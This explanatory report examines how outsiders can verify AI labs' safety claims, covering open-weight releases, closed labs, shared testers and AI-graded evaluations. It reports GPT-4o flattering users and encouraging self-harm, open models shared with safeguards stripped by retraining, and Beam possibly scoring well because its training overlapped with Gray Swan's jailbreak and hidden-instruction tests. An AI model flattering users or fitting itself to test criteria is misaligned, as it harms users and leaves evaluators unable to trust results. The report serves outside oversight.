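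The hardware limits who can check these claims. Inkling's uncompressed weights need at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A university group could rent these for a short test but might struggle to pay for a long study. Inkling 2 Mini runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can check Thinking Machines' claims about it.

To repeat a lab's safety test, outsiders also need access to the test itself. Using its own Iris Safety Evaluations (ISE), Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. In its November report, Reflection promised to release ISE in the following weeks. Casper and colleagues argue that openness about methods and evaluations matters as well as openness about weights. They also point out that model cards often omit how much training data a developer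 filtered, which makes it hard to compare filtering across labs.

A developer that makes a model's weights public loses control over what happens to the model. People have already shared thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this more laborious.

A developer also can't correct a mistake in copies that other people already have. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model found after release to be able to generate child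 sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

Public weights therefore allow the strongest check only after the lab can no longer act on a bad result. Inkling's BioTIER score, for example, appeared almost four months after the weights did. Thinking Machines can use the score in developing its next model, and companies that use Inkling can treat it as a warning, but it can't affect the original release. An open-weight lab therefore needs credible outside tests before release even more than a closed lab does. Holding weights back until the testers have finished, as Thinking Machines planned for Inkling 2 Small, makes sense.

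### Labs that release nothing

A tester like Gray Swan or a competitor like Reflection can't examine SSI's model, if it has one, because outsiders have no weights to download and no service to query. They can learn about its safety only if SSI invites them, which lets SSI choose who visits, what they see and what they may publish. An invited tester who wants to return also has a reason to soften criticism. Nvidia has seen SSI's research privately but hasn't published an assessment.

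SSI could change this without releasing a model. It could give an organization such as METR access to its training plans, security and internal test results, with the right to publish findings on fixed dates. An arrangement on Anthropic's scale would bring six outsiders into a company of about 50 people, which would be a burden and might expose the ideas SSI most wants to protect. Two assessors would be more practical. The right to publish matters more than the number of assessors, because the public would learn nothing from a private report.

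The same reasoning applies to AMI Labs, Ineffable and Discovery Loop, though less urgently while their systems are weak. Ineffable might benefit most from early outside visitors, because the safety of its systems depends heavily on the reward it chooses, and visitors could review that reward before a long training run begins.

### When labs share testers

A few organizations do much of this work. METR has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo works inside OpenAI and tested Inkling. Irregular tested Beam and, under its former name, Pattern Labs, assessed another large developer's model. The biosecurity organization SecureBio supplied the questions or the human comparison scores for all seven of Reflection's biological tests.

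Shared tests make labs' results comparable. Reflection could rank 13 models because they all got the same questions under nearly the same conditions. If each lab wrote its own biology test, nobody could tell whether a score of 60 per cent at one company was worse than 50 per cent at another. A tester who has worked with several labs can also notice when one skips something the others do.

But if a shared test misses a danger, every lab that uses the test will overlook it. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and none of the seven biological tests measures whether someone could do the work in a laboratory. A model could be unusually good at guiding a beginner through a failed experiment, and these tests would not detect it.

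AI graders are another shared weakness. Reflection used a jury of three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, to grade three of the tests, and it was also testing all three. AI graders tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them, so the jury may have scored some competitors too highly. A majority vote reduces this problem only if the three models make different mistakes.

The DNA-screening test shows how a marking scheme can miss a new method. The jury gave high marks for recognized strategies, but Beam often proposed others and received little or no credit. Reflection thinks those plans were poor, and it may be right. But a model that found a dangerous method its examiners hadn't thought of could also get a low score because the method wasn't a recognized one. This would be a particular problem for a new lab whose model really approached problems differently.

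Beam's training also overlapped with its tests. Gray Swan supplied jailbreak and hidden-instruction data for Beam's safety training, then tested Beam against both kinds of attack. Reflection's own ISE test uses a judge similar to the one that rewarded Beam during training. Good results may therefore be partly due to Beam learning the criteria used in these tests.

The scores are consistent with that concern. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests on ISE but only 64.6 per cent of the high-risk requests on BioTIER, which SecureBio designed. However, ISE covers many kinds of harm, so the gap may arise because biology is a harder subject for Beam. Reflection could find out by having a firm that supplied none of the training data write new requests in each of ISE's categories and publish the score.
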